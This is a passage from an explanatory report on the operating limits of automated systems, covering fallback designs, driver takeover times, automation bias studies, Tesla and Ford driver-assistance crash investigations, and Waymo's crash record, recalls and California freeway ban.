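Simplex needs a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a definition of safety that instruments can check, such as limits on distance and speed. Nobody has a simple verified program that can take over reading a chest scan, so the fallback there is a doctor. Simplex also loses much of its value if its parts share a weakness. If the decision module gets its distances from the same camera model as the complex controller, both fail when that model misses an obstacle.

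### Stopping, and handing over to a person

The most common simple fallback is a safe stop, such as a self-driving car pulling onto the hard shoulder. The car's sensors must keep working after the alarm until it gets there, and it needs a safe place to pull over. Stopping immediately is easier but may leave the car in a live traffic lane.

Some systems can do less without stopping entirely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes a care robot that visits residents' rooms. If a corridor is dimly lit, the robot can continue at a lower maximum speed, and if one room is closed for a medical procedure, it skips that room and visits the others. False alarms are less disruptive when they only restrict the system, so engineers can use a more sensitive monitor.

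Handing control to a person works well if the task can wait, as in weld inspection, where a human inspector can safely take a minute to look at a photograph.

Handing control back to a person is much harder in a moving vehicle. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control when the car asked them to in non-emergency conditions. The median was about 4.5 seconds after watching the road and about 6 seconds after reading. Times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, about 67 miles an hour, covers 180 metres in 6 seconds and 780 metres in 26. A system that allowed only the median time would leave half of drivers without enough time to take over.

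Drivers also need time to regain stable steering after they take the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that this took drivers in a simulator around 35 to 40 seconds after automation ended.

Handover therefore suits exits the system can predict. A car approaching the edge of its mapped area can ask the driver to take over a minute in advance. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a way to extend this to other exits by training a monitor to predict from recent observations whether the system is about to leave its limits. For sudden exits, such as a sensor failure, the car needs its own fallback until the driver is ready. It must also be able to stop by itself if the driver never responds.

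### When there is no safe state

Some systems have no state that is always safe to enter. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. If its runway detector fails during the approach, the pilots or another system can break off the landing and climb away, but this requires enough height, fuel and engine power. A car stopped on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. A ventilator that shuts down when its controller detects a fault may kill the patient.

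Designers of such systems have two main options. They can provide a second way to finish the task, such as a simpler controller with its own sensors and power supply, or they can set the operating limits so that a safe state is always within reach. Twin-engine airliners, for example, must stay within a set flying time of a suitable airport. The limit depends on how far the aircraft can safely fly on one engine, so it accounts for flight after an engine failure as well as normal operation.

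If neither option is possible, detecting an exit may give a warning but cannot make the system safe. The argument for reliance then depends on the other half of the fourth premise, that nothing takes the system outside its limits during use. This may be realistic for a short operation in controlled conditions, but rarely for a long journey through changing weather.

### Promises that depend on assumptions

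The monitor, the switch and the fallback each work only under certain conditions. Engineers analyse such combinations with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each part guarantees something only if stated assumptions hold. One part's guarantee can serve as another part's assumption. For the braking car, the chain might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ice monitor | Its temperature and moisture sensors work | The road is not icy |
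| Distance sensor | There is no thick fog | The measured gap is correct |
| Decision module | The measured gap is correct | It switches with at least 50 metres left |
| Simple controller | It has 50 metres, and the road is not icy | The car stops before the obstacle |

If a moisture sensor fails and the road is icy, the guarantee that the car will stop no longer holds, even though the decision module and the simple controller work as designed. A single false assumption invalidates every guarantee that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

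Engineers can attach probabilities to the guarantees. If each of three parts meets its guarantee with probability 99%, the guarantee for the whole chain holds with probability at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2, or 97%, whether or not the failures are independent.

Many assumptions fail only slightly. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* therefore proposes guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. If tyres grip 10% less than expected, the braking distance in the paper's example grows from 40 metres to about 44.4, and a decision module that switches at 55 metres still leaves enough room. This approach requires measuring how far an assumption is from holding. That is easy for tyre grip, but according to the paper, no suitable measure exists yet for the meaning of instructions and plans written in ordinary language.

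The same kind of analysis shows how much the fourth premise contributes to a safety claim. Suppose again that exits occur in 1 use in 1,000 and that the monitor catches 95% of them. The fallback works 98% of the time, and every unhandled exit causes an accident. The system then fails to handle 5% + 95% × 2%, or 6.9%, of exits, which gives about one accident in 14,500 uses. If the developer claims fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses, exits alone account for more than two-thirds of the failures that this claim allows. If the monitor caught only 45% of exits, the rate would be about one accident in 1,800 uses, and the claim would be false even if the system never failed inside its limits.

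Developers can also easily overestimate the 98%, because they may test a fallback mainly in good conditions, and it has to work just after an exit, when conditions are often bad. The fog that takes a car outside its limits can also hide the hard shoulder from the sensors it needs to pull over. A fallback therefore needs its own operating limits that extend beyond the main system's, and developers have to test it in those additional conditions.

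## Whether users know the limits and keep to them

Many systems rely partly on users to keep them within their limits, because no instrument checks every stated condition. For these systems, the fourth premise in the argument for reliance holds only if users know the limits, notice when they are about to cross one, and act on it. A driver can take a well-tested system outside its limits in seconds by turning on automated steering on the wrong road, and a consultant can do the same by giving a chatbot a task it cannot do. Driverless taxis avoid this problem because they have no driver to misuse them.

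### Calibrated trust and automation bias

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) calls trust *calibrated* when it matches what a system can do. People who trust the system too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little ignore it where it would help.

For operating limits to help, users also have to trust the system less outside them. Suppose a program answers 95% of tax questions and 45% of pension questions correctly, and an accountant asks equal numbers of both. If the accountant expects it to be right 70% of the time on either topic, that estimate is correct on average, but the accountant trusts the program too little on tax and too much on pensions.

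*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system does not point out. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to classify 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents, and all three labelled the same 147 (11%) as involving over-reliance. This percentage is only a rough guide to how common over-reliance is, because people choose which incidents to report.

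### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment testing whether professionals could tell when a task was beyond a model's ability. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on writing prompts. Consultants who performed well could earn a larger bonus.

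About half the consultants worked on 18 product development tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but they also received interviews with company insiders that contained details that changed the answer. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and all the material.

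| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with prompt training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Even among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with AI wrote more coherent arguments, according to graders who did not know the right answer. A manager reading their work would therefore have had less reason to suspect an error. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly found that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from human judges.

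Prompt training did not help and may have hurt, although the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant. The experiment used only one task beyond the model's ability, so the size of the drop may not generalise. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but the result still shows that experts working in their own field can fail to notice when a task is beyond a model's ability.

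### Can people judge where current models fail?

More recent experiments suggest that people can learn how far to trust a model if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions after open-ended conversations with models that tried to persuade them. Those who received feedback adjusted their reliance to the model's reliability. In final trials without feedback, the models changed participants' minds 89% of the time when participants had started with low confidence in their own answer, and 44% when they had started with high confidence. In one experiment, reliance was already 83% on the first trial, so people did not build up this trust gradually.

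Users learn much less from feedback when failures are rare. Suppose a driving system fails on one in 10,000 trips on roads outside its limits, a hundred times its failure rate on the roads it was designed for. A driver who uses it for 500 trips on the wrong roads has a 95% chance of never seeing it fail, and each uneventful trip makes the driver more confident about using it there.

Another approach is to give users more information with each answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The last column below is calculated for an AI that is right 80% of the time.

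| What people saw | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| The answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 51.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 61.9% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 80.9% |

Showing probabilities made people reject more of the AI's answers, including correct ones. Explanations from a language model worked best, but people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Accepting every answer would give 80% accuracy, and at this error rate the explanations add only about one percentage point.

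A confidence display can also mislead users if the model estimates its own ability poorly. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences and found that the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy, but human experts' ratings of how feasible each prediction was did. People with the right knowledge can therefore sometimes judge where a model will fail, at least when someone asks them to consider each question.

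Teaching users about a model's weaknesses has had mixed results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, confirmed that models often fail on recognisable types of question. Teaching people these patterns helped them anticipate errors, but did not make the person and the model more accurate as a team.

### Driver assistance outside its conditions

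Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The US National Transportation Safety Board notes in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that decades of research have found that people are bad at monitoring automation.

In 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla hit a truck crossing a divided highway while Autopilot was on. According to BloombergNEF, Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads with junctions like this one, but the software let them do so at up to 90 mph. New Equipment Digest reports that the driver had received seven warnings to put his hands on the wheel. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers add safeguards to stop drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for.

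The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later reviewed 956 crashes from before August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or not involved, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of the 211, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. One Tesla hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Virginia in July 2023, seven years after the similar crash in Florida.

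In one group of crashes, the drivers had all met Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. In another 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have unknowingly turned off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. Drivers cannot keep the steering within its limits if they do not know whether it is on.

These counts do not show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than driving by hand. Tesla learns about crashes mainly when airbags or similar devices deploy, which happens in only a minority of crashes, so nobody has a reliable crash rate. But NHTSA concluded that drivers expected the system to do more than it could, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

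In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the US, to update their software. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened* quotes the remedy, which included controls for drivers who used automatic steering outside motorways and suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use automatic steering on other roads. By January 2026, about 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

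In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall remedy was enough. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it listed 20 crashes after the update and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars in four months are hard to interpret without the mileage, but a safeguard that drivers can turn off is unlikely to stop those who want to ignore the limit.

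NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which also requires supervision. In March 2026, the agency moved that investigation to a stage that usually precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek says the investigation concerns how the system handles reduced visibility.

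Courts have disagreed about how much responsibility Tesla bears. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone with Autopilot on, drove through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. A jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla's appeal was pending in July. In another Autopilot case in 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse.

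### Instructions, warnings and lockouts

A manufacturer can tell users about a limit in advance, warn them when they cross it, or prevent the system from working outside it.

| Method | Evidence from driver assistance | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The driver in the 2016 Florida crash used Autopilot on a type of road Tesla had warned against | Cheap for the maker, but users have to remember the limit and recognise when it applies |
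| Warnings | The same driver had seven warnings to hold the wheel | Needs sensors; false alarms teach people to ignore it |
| Lockout | Ford's hands-free system works only on approved roads, but has had fatal crashes on them | Needs sensors or maps; blocks some safe uses |

This evidence comes mostly from crash investigations, which show when a method failed but not how many crashes it prevented. Instructions and warnings cannot guarantee compliance, as the investigations show, but a lockout can guarantee it for any limit that an instrument can check.

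Ford's BlueCruise shows that a lockout can work correctly and still allow a system to be used in dangerous conditions. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB praised BlueCruise's restriction to approved roads. But in early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on approved motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The cars' collision avoidance systems probably couldn't handle approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night, and the lockout did not prevent hands-free driving in those conditions.

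Ford also used a camera to check where drivers were looking. In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for one second in total, in three short glances, and each glance reset the alert timer. The driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, a European safety rating scheme, requires systems to detect 10 seconds of accumulated distraction within 30 seconds. A stricter alert might still have failed, since the driver had already received two alerts in those last 30 seconds. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this, the system recorded that the person was watching the road when they were looking at the phone.

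Better automation may make drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did considerably more things besides driving when they used a newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than when they used an older one from the same manufacturer. Improving a system within its limits can therefore lead people to supervise it less closely when it operates outside them.

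Lockouts work best when the user tries to turn the system on, because a sudden refusal while the system is driving creates the handover problem described earlier. A maximum speed is easier to enforce during a trip, because the car can slow down without handing over control. Ford's hands-on mode allows speeds up to 113 mph. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB asked for federal guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what the whole system can do.

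### The case for leaving users discretion

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues against requiring such safeguards in its brief supporting Tesla's appeal, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). It says that restricting Autopilot to certain roads and monitoring drivers with cameras were not standard in 2019, that no manufacturer can prevent every reckless use, and that longer warnings could lead people to ignore all of them. The Chamber also warns that companies may drop driver assistance if including it obliges them to add further safeguards, and that more people would die as a result.

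The last argument would be strong if driver assistance saved many more people than its misuse killed, but the brief gives no figures. Its example of a dangerous safeguard is automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, which could brake when there is no hazard. Restricting Autopilot to certain roads does not carry that risk. The brief also says that the Key Largo driver was pressing the accelerator and overriding the system. In that case, a lockout would have helped only if he would have paid more attention without Autopilot.

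User discretion is easier to justify when the limits are stricter than necessary. Developers often exclude conditions because they have not tested them, and a user may know that the system works under those conditions. Doctors sometimes use medical devices beyond their approved purpose for this reason. A lockout would prevent these uses along with the dangerous ones.

Whether a lockout is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose automated steering outside its limits adds one crash per 10,000 trips, and its convenience is worth $2 a trip. A lockout gives up $20,000 of convenience for each crash it prevents, which is a good trade if the crashes are serious. The case for letting users decide is also weaker when other people bear the risk. A driver may accept extra danger for convenience, but the people standing beside the parked car in Key Largo had no say in that choice.

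A lockout would have been much harder to justify for the consultants. GPT-4 helped with most of the tasks in the experiment, and a firm can have someone check a recommendation before acting on it. The firm would also have had to know which tasks to block. The researchers needed several rounds of testing to find tasks clearly within or beyond GPT-4's ability, and a list based on those tests could have become outdated with the next model.

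## Self-driving cars

A driverless taxi has no driver to take it outside its limits, so its safety depends on how the company and its regulators set those limits and how the car behaves inside them. Waymo offers the best evidence on both. It publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates, and its recall reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describe what went wrong. Published comparisons show that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. But in 2026 the cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses, and in November California banned them from its freeways.

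### How a driverless service grows

Waymo needs approval from two California regulators before it can carry passengers in a new area. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission approves the company's passenger safety plan. Until late 2025, Waymo could operate in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved the new Ojai vehicle and a much larger area that included San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the commission to approve an updated safety plan. The commission approved it on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

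These approvals set the limits, and Waymo decides how much of the permitted range to use. It starts with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its cars drove on California freeways for years before it offered the public rides there in November 2025. A year later, it used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Other expansions are much quicker. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of added coverage in five cities within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

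Waymo also has internal limits, which it calls the "approved scope of operation" in its recall reports. It can narrow them within a day by changing the cars' maps or suspending service in certain weather.

The California DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026, giving state regulators faster ways to act. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary no-entry zones for public safety incidents. Driverless cars already inside a zone must leave, and no others may enter. If a company's cars break this rule, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

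Widening the limits can take many months because it requires new evidence that the system works in the larger area. Narrowing them can take a day, since a reason to doubt the old evidence is enough.

### The crash record inside the limits

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reviews the main comparisons between automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers, several of them by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that over 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. By 2025 they had data from 56.7 million miles, enough to divide the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower.

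Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because the people who file them are outside the company. In a study published in December 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims against Waymo with those expected for human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injury. The researchers estimated that human drivers would have generated 78 and 26 claims over the same distance, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower. Liability claims leave out most crashes in which another driver was clearly at fault, so they are a better measure of how often the cars cause harm than of how often they crash.

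The most recent outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by car insurers. In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure quoted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Both figures can be right, because the first includes many minor collisions and the second does not.

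Even 56.7 million miles is too little driving to learn much about deaths. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 54% chance of driving that far without a death.

### How the human comparison works

Taxis do most of their driving in busy places, so comparing their crash rate with an average driver's would understate their safety. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. Residents do 30% of their driving in the centre, so they average 2.9. A taxi fleet does 80% of its driving there, and human drivers with that mix would average 4.4. If the fleet has 2.2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 24% below the residents' average but 50% below that of human drivers with the same mix.

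Researchers have compared self-driving cars with human drivers in roughly the same places. Di Lillo and colleagues calibrated insurance claims for human drivers by postal code, and Teoh and colleagues matched areas and years. But conditions also vary within a postal code. If Waymo suspends service when roads may flood, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous hours, while people who have to get home still drive in them. Matching by area does not correct for this.

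The result also depends on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as well, which have newer safety features. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Neither benchmark isolates sober, attentive drivers, who would be closer to the "competent" human driver in the new United Nations regulation.

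Comparisons of injuries are also skewed because taxis often travel empty between passengers, and an empty car has no occupants to hurt. In 167 driverless crashes that Jang examined, 52% of the cars were empty. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the 167 crashes, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, somebody was hurt in 44% of crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They may still be a real benefit because they expose fewer people to harm, but they do not show that the software drives more safely.

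### Which crashes remain

Most driverless companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang's paper, from November 2026, instead compares the share of crashes of each type, which requires only a list of crashes.

Jang compiled 2,450 separate incidents, dated 2021 to 2026, from the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. He used a language model to assign each written description to one of the categories that NHTSA uses for human drivers' crashes. The human data ended in 2024, so the comparison covers 828 of the incidents, of which at most 576 were driverless. Companies must report much smaller collisions than people would report to the police, so Jang tried several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that appeared under all of them.

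He found two such differences. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 19% to 56% as large.

One type of crash can make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes whether the fleet's overall crash rate is lower or higher. If the fleet has 70% fewer crashes overall and 90% fewer of that type, the type's share falls to a third of the human figure. The share also falls to a third if the fleet has twice as many crashes overall and two-thirds as many of that type. For Waymo, the mileage studies suggest that the first case applies, because Kusano and colleagues found large reductions in both intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

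The driverless cars also rarely ran into the back of other vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. Among human drivers, striking and being struck are equally common, since every such crash has one driver in each role. The imbalance could partly reflect a driving style that gets the car hit, such as braking abruptly. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving before rear-end crashes, but the data cannot rule it out.

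The finding about turns is less secure than the one about single-vehicle crashes. The language model classified the crash type correctly in 74% of the cases that Jang could check, and official records lack the detail needed to check turns across a path. The companies' descriptions also influenced the model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

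The mix of crashes and the 56.7 million miles predate Waymo's public freeway service, so they come from a fleet that mainly carried passengers on city streets. Adding freeways brought higher speeds and different hazards.

### Failures in permitted conditions

US manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA and provide a remedy. Waymo owns its cars, so a Waymo recall usually means a software update. Waymo filed five recall reports related to its operating limits between December 2025 and November 2026.

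| Report | Problem | Cars | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, complete before the report |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded lanes | 3,791 | Narrower limits while Waymo developed a fix |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; no fix as of 30 November |
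| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update, complete before the report |

The school bus problem began with an August 2025 software update that changed how Waymo's cars predict the behaviour of other road users, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo finished updating the fleet with a fix on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

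Cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review in November 2026 to decide whether the remedy was adequate, and that NHTSA said most of the incidents it knew of came after the update. This doesn't prove that the fix had no effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the review. If 49 of 100 incidents happened in those nine weeks and 51 in the next 50, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. Outsiders cannot calculate the real change, because the total is withheld from the public version of NHTSA's notice, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations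 since March. But a remedy is supposed to remove a defect, so a lower rate would not be enough.

The flooding recall followed a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow its operating limits, excluding conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy.

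On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software either failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

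The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give them more priority and slow down near them. Waymo also tried to keep cars away from planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes in the autumn. Its new recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

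On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV said that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones, where people were working, posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

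Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. On 19 November, it filed the two recalls, each of which covers 4,488 vehicles. The recall concerning police followed a collision. A Waymo car followed an officer's traffic directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update for this recall on 6 November. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes at the end of the month.

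### Why a good average did not prevent this

A crash rate excludes dangerous driving that happens to end without a crash. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn did not change Waymo's crash rate, but a car travelling at speed through a closed lane could easily kill a worker. The DMV acted without waiting for such a death, and its decision is consistent with the studies that found Waymo's cars safer on average.

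The average would hardly change even if such incidents did cause crashes, because they are rare. Suppose a fleet has 70% fewer crashes than human drivers on 999 of every 1,000 miles, but ten times as many as human drivers on the remaining mile, which passes a closed lane. If human drivers crash equally often on every mile, the fleet still has 69% fewer crashes overall. Only separate figures for closed lanes would show the higher crash rate there.

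Waymo's stated limits allowed freeway driving and did not mention construction, so a car that entered a lane closed for construction was still within them. The argument for reliance therefore failed at its first premise, because good overall performance within the limits did not mean adequate performance in every condition they allowed.

The failures also came in clusters. The two freeway recalls describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones, and 18 of them appear to have happened on four days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at a closure, whereas human drivers make different ones, so ten cars at one closure are not ten independent tests.

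The published accounts give the number of times cars entered closed lanes but not the number of times they passed one safely. Eleven entries in about six weeks might therefore be one in 100 closures or one in 100,000. By the test-count formula, supporting a claim of fewer than one entry in 1,000 closures would require about 3,000 encounters without an entry, spread over many different closures.

### What narrower limits can fix

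The flooding recall and the freeway ban both dealt with an unsafe condition by excluding it from the operating limits. This gave quick protection without anyone having to fully understand the fault, but the new limits had to exclude much more than the dangerous condition.

A limit works only if the car can tell when it applies. One cause of the construction incidents was that the software did not recognise the construction zone. A rule against entering construction zones would not have helped those cars, because they would have broken it without detecting it. A ban on freeways is enforceable because a car can use its map to tell whether it is on one. Similarly, Waymo's response to flooding relied on weather and maps, because its cars had shown that they might detect deep water and still drive into it.

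Waymo could narrow its cars' operating limits around closures that highway agencies announce in advance, and the June remedy included steps toward this. But police traffic breaks and emergency closures may not be scheduled, so the car has to recognise them itself or avoid the roads where they could be most dangerous.

School buses are harder to avoid because they stop on ordinary residential streets. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo not to operate near schools, and Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, says the request covered the times when students arrive and leave. A limit based on school locations and timetables would be easy to enforce and would mean fewer children near the cars, but it would not cover bus stops elsewhere. To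 avoid every school bus stop, Waymo might have to suspend service in whole neighbourhoods twice a day.

Children near schools can also be in danger when no bus is involved. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The crash happened during normal drop-off hours, so an operating limit that barred driving near schools at those times would have kept the car away.

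If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, narrower limits may put some passengers at greater risk by moving their trips to more dangerous cars. However, most of the published evidence for Waymo's safety comes from surface streets, where its California service continues. The ban therefore removes a part of the service with strong evidence of a particular danger and only weak evidence of a benefit. Excluding all the streets where school buses stop would be harder to justify, because it would remove much of the surface-street service, which has the best safety record.

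Waymo and the regulators also judge the failures by different standards. Waymo emphasises that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and its safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall. Wilson reports that Waymo also considers recall procedures unsuited to continually improved software. NHTSA asks whether the remedy removed the defect. Frequent updates can correct a fault across the whole fleet in days, but an update also introduced the school bus fault, so their speed is a reason to check each one carefully.

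Before the DMV lifts the freeway ban, Waymo will have to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. For now, it plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist protects road workers during the tests but makes the results harder to interpret. If the specialist takes over as the car approaches a row of cones, nobody will see whether the car would have stopped on its own.

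## Aircraft

Aviation suits operating limits better than almost any other field. Aircraft instruments already measure many of the relevant conditions, such as altitude, airspeed and air temperature. Air traffic controllers, published routes and approved airports restrict where aircraft fly and how close they come to each other. Pilots train on each type of aircraft they fly and learn its limits, whereas a car owner can turn on automated steering without any training.

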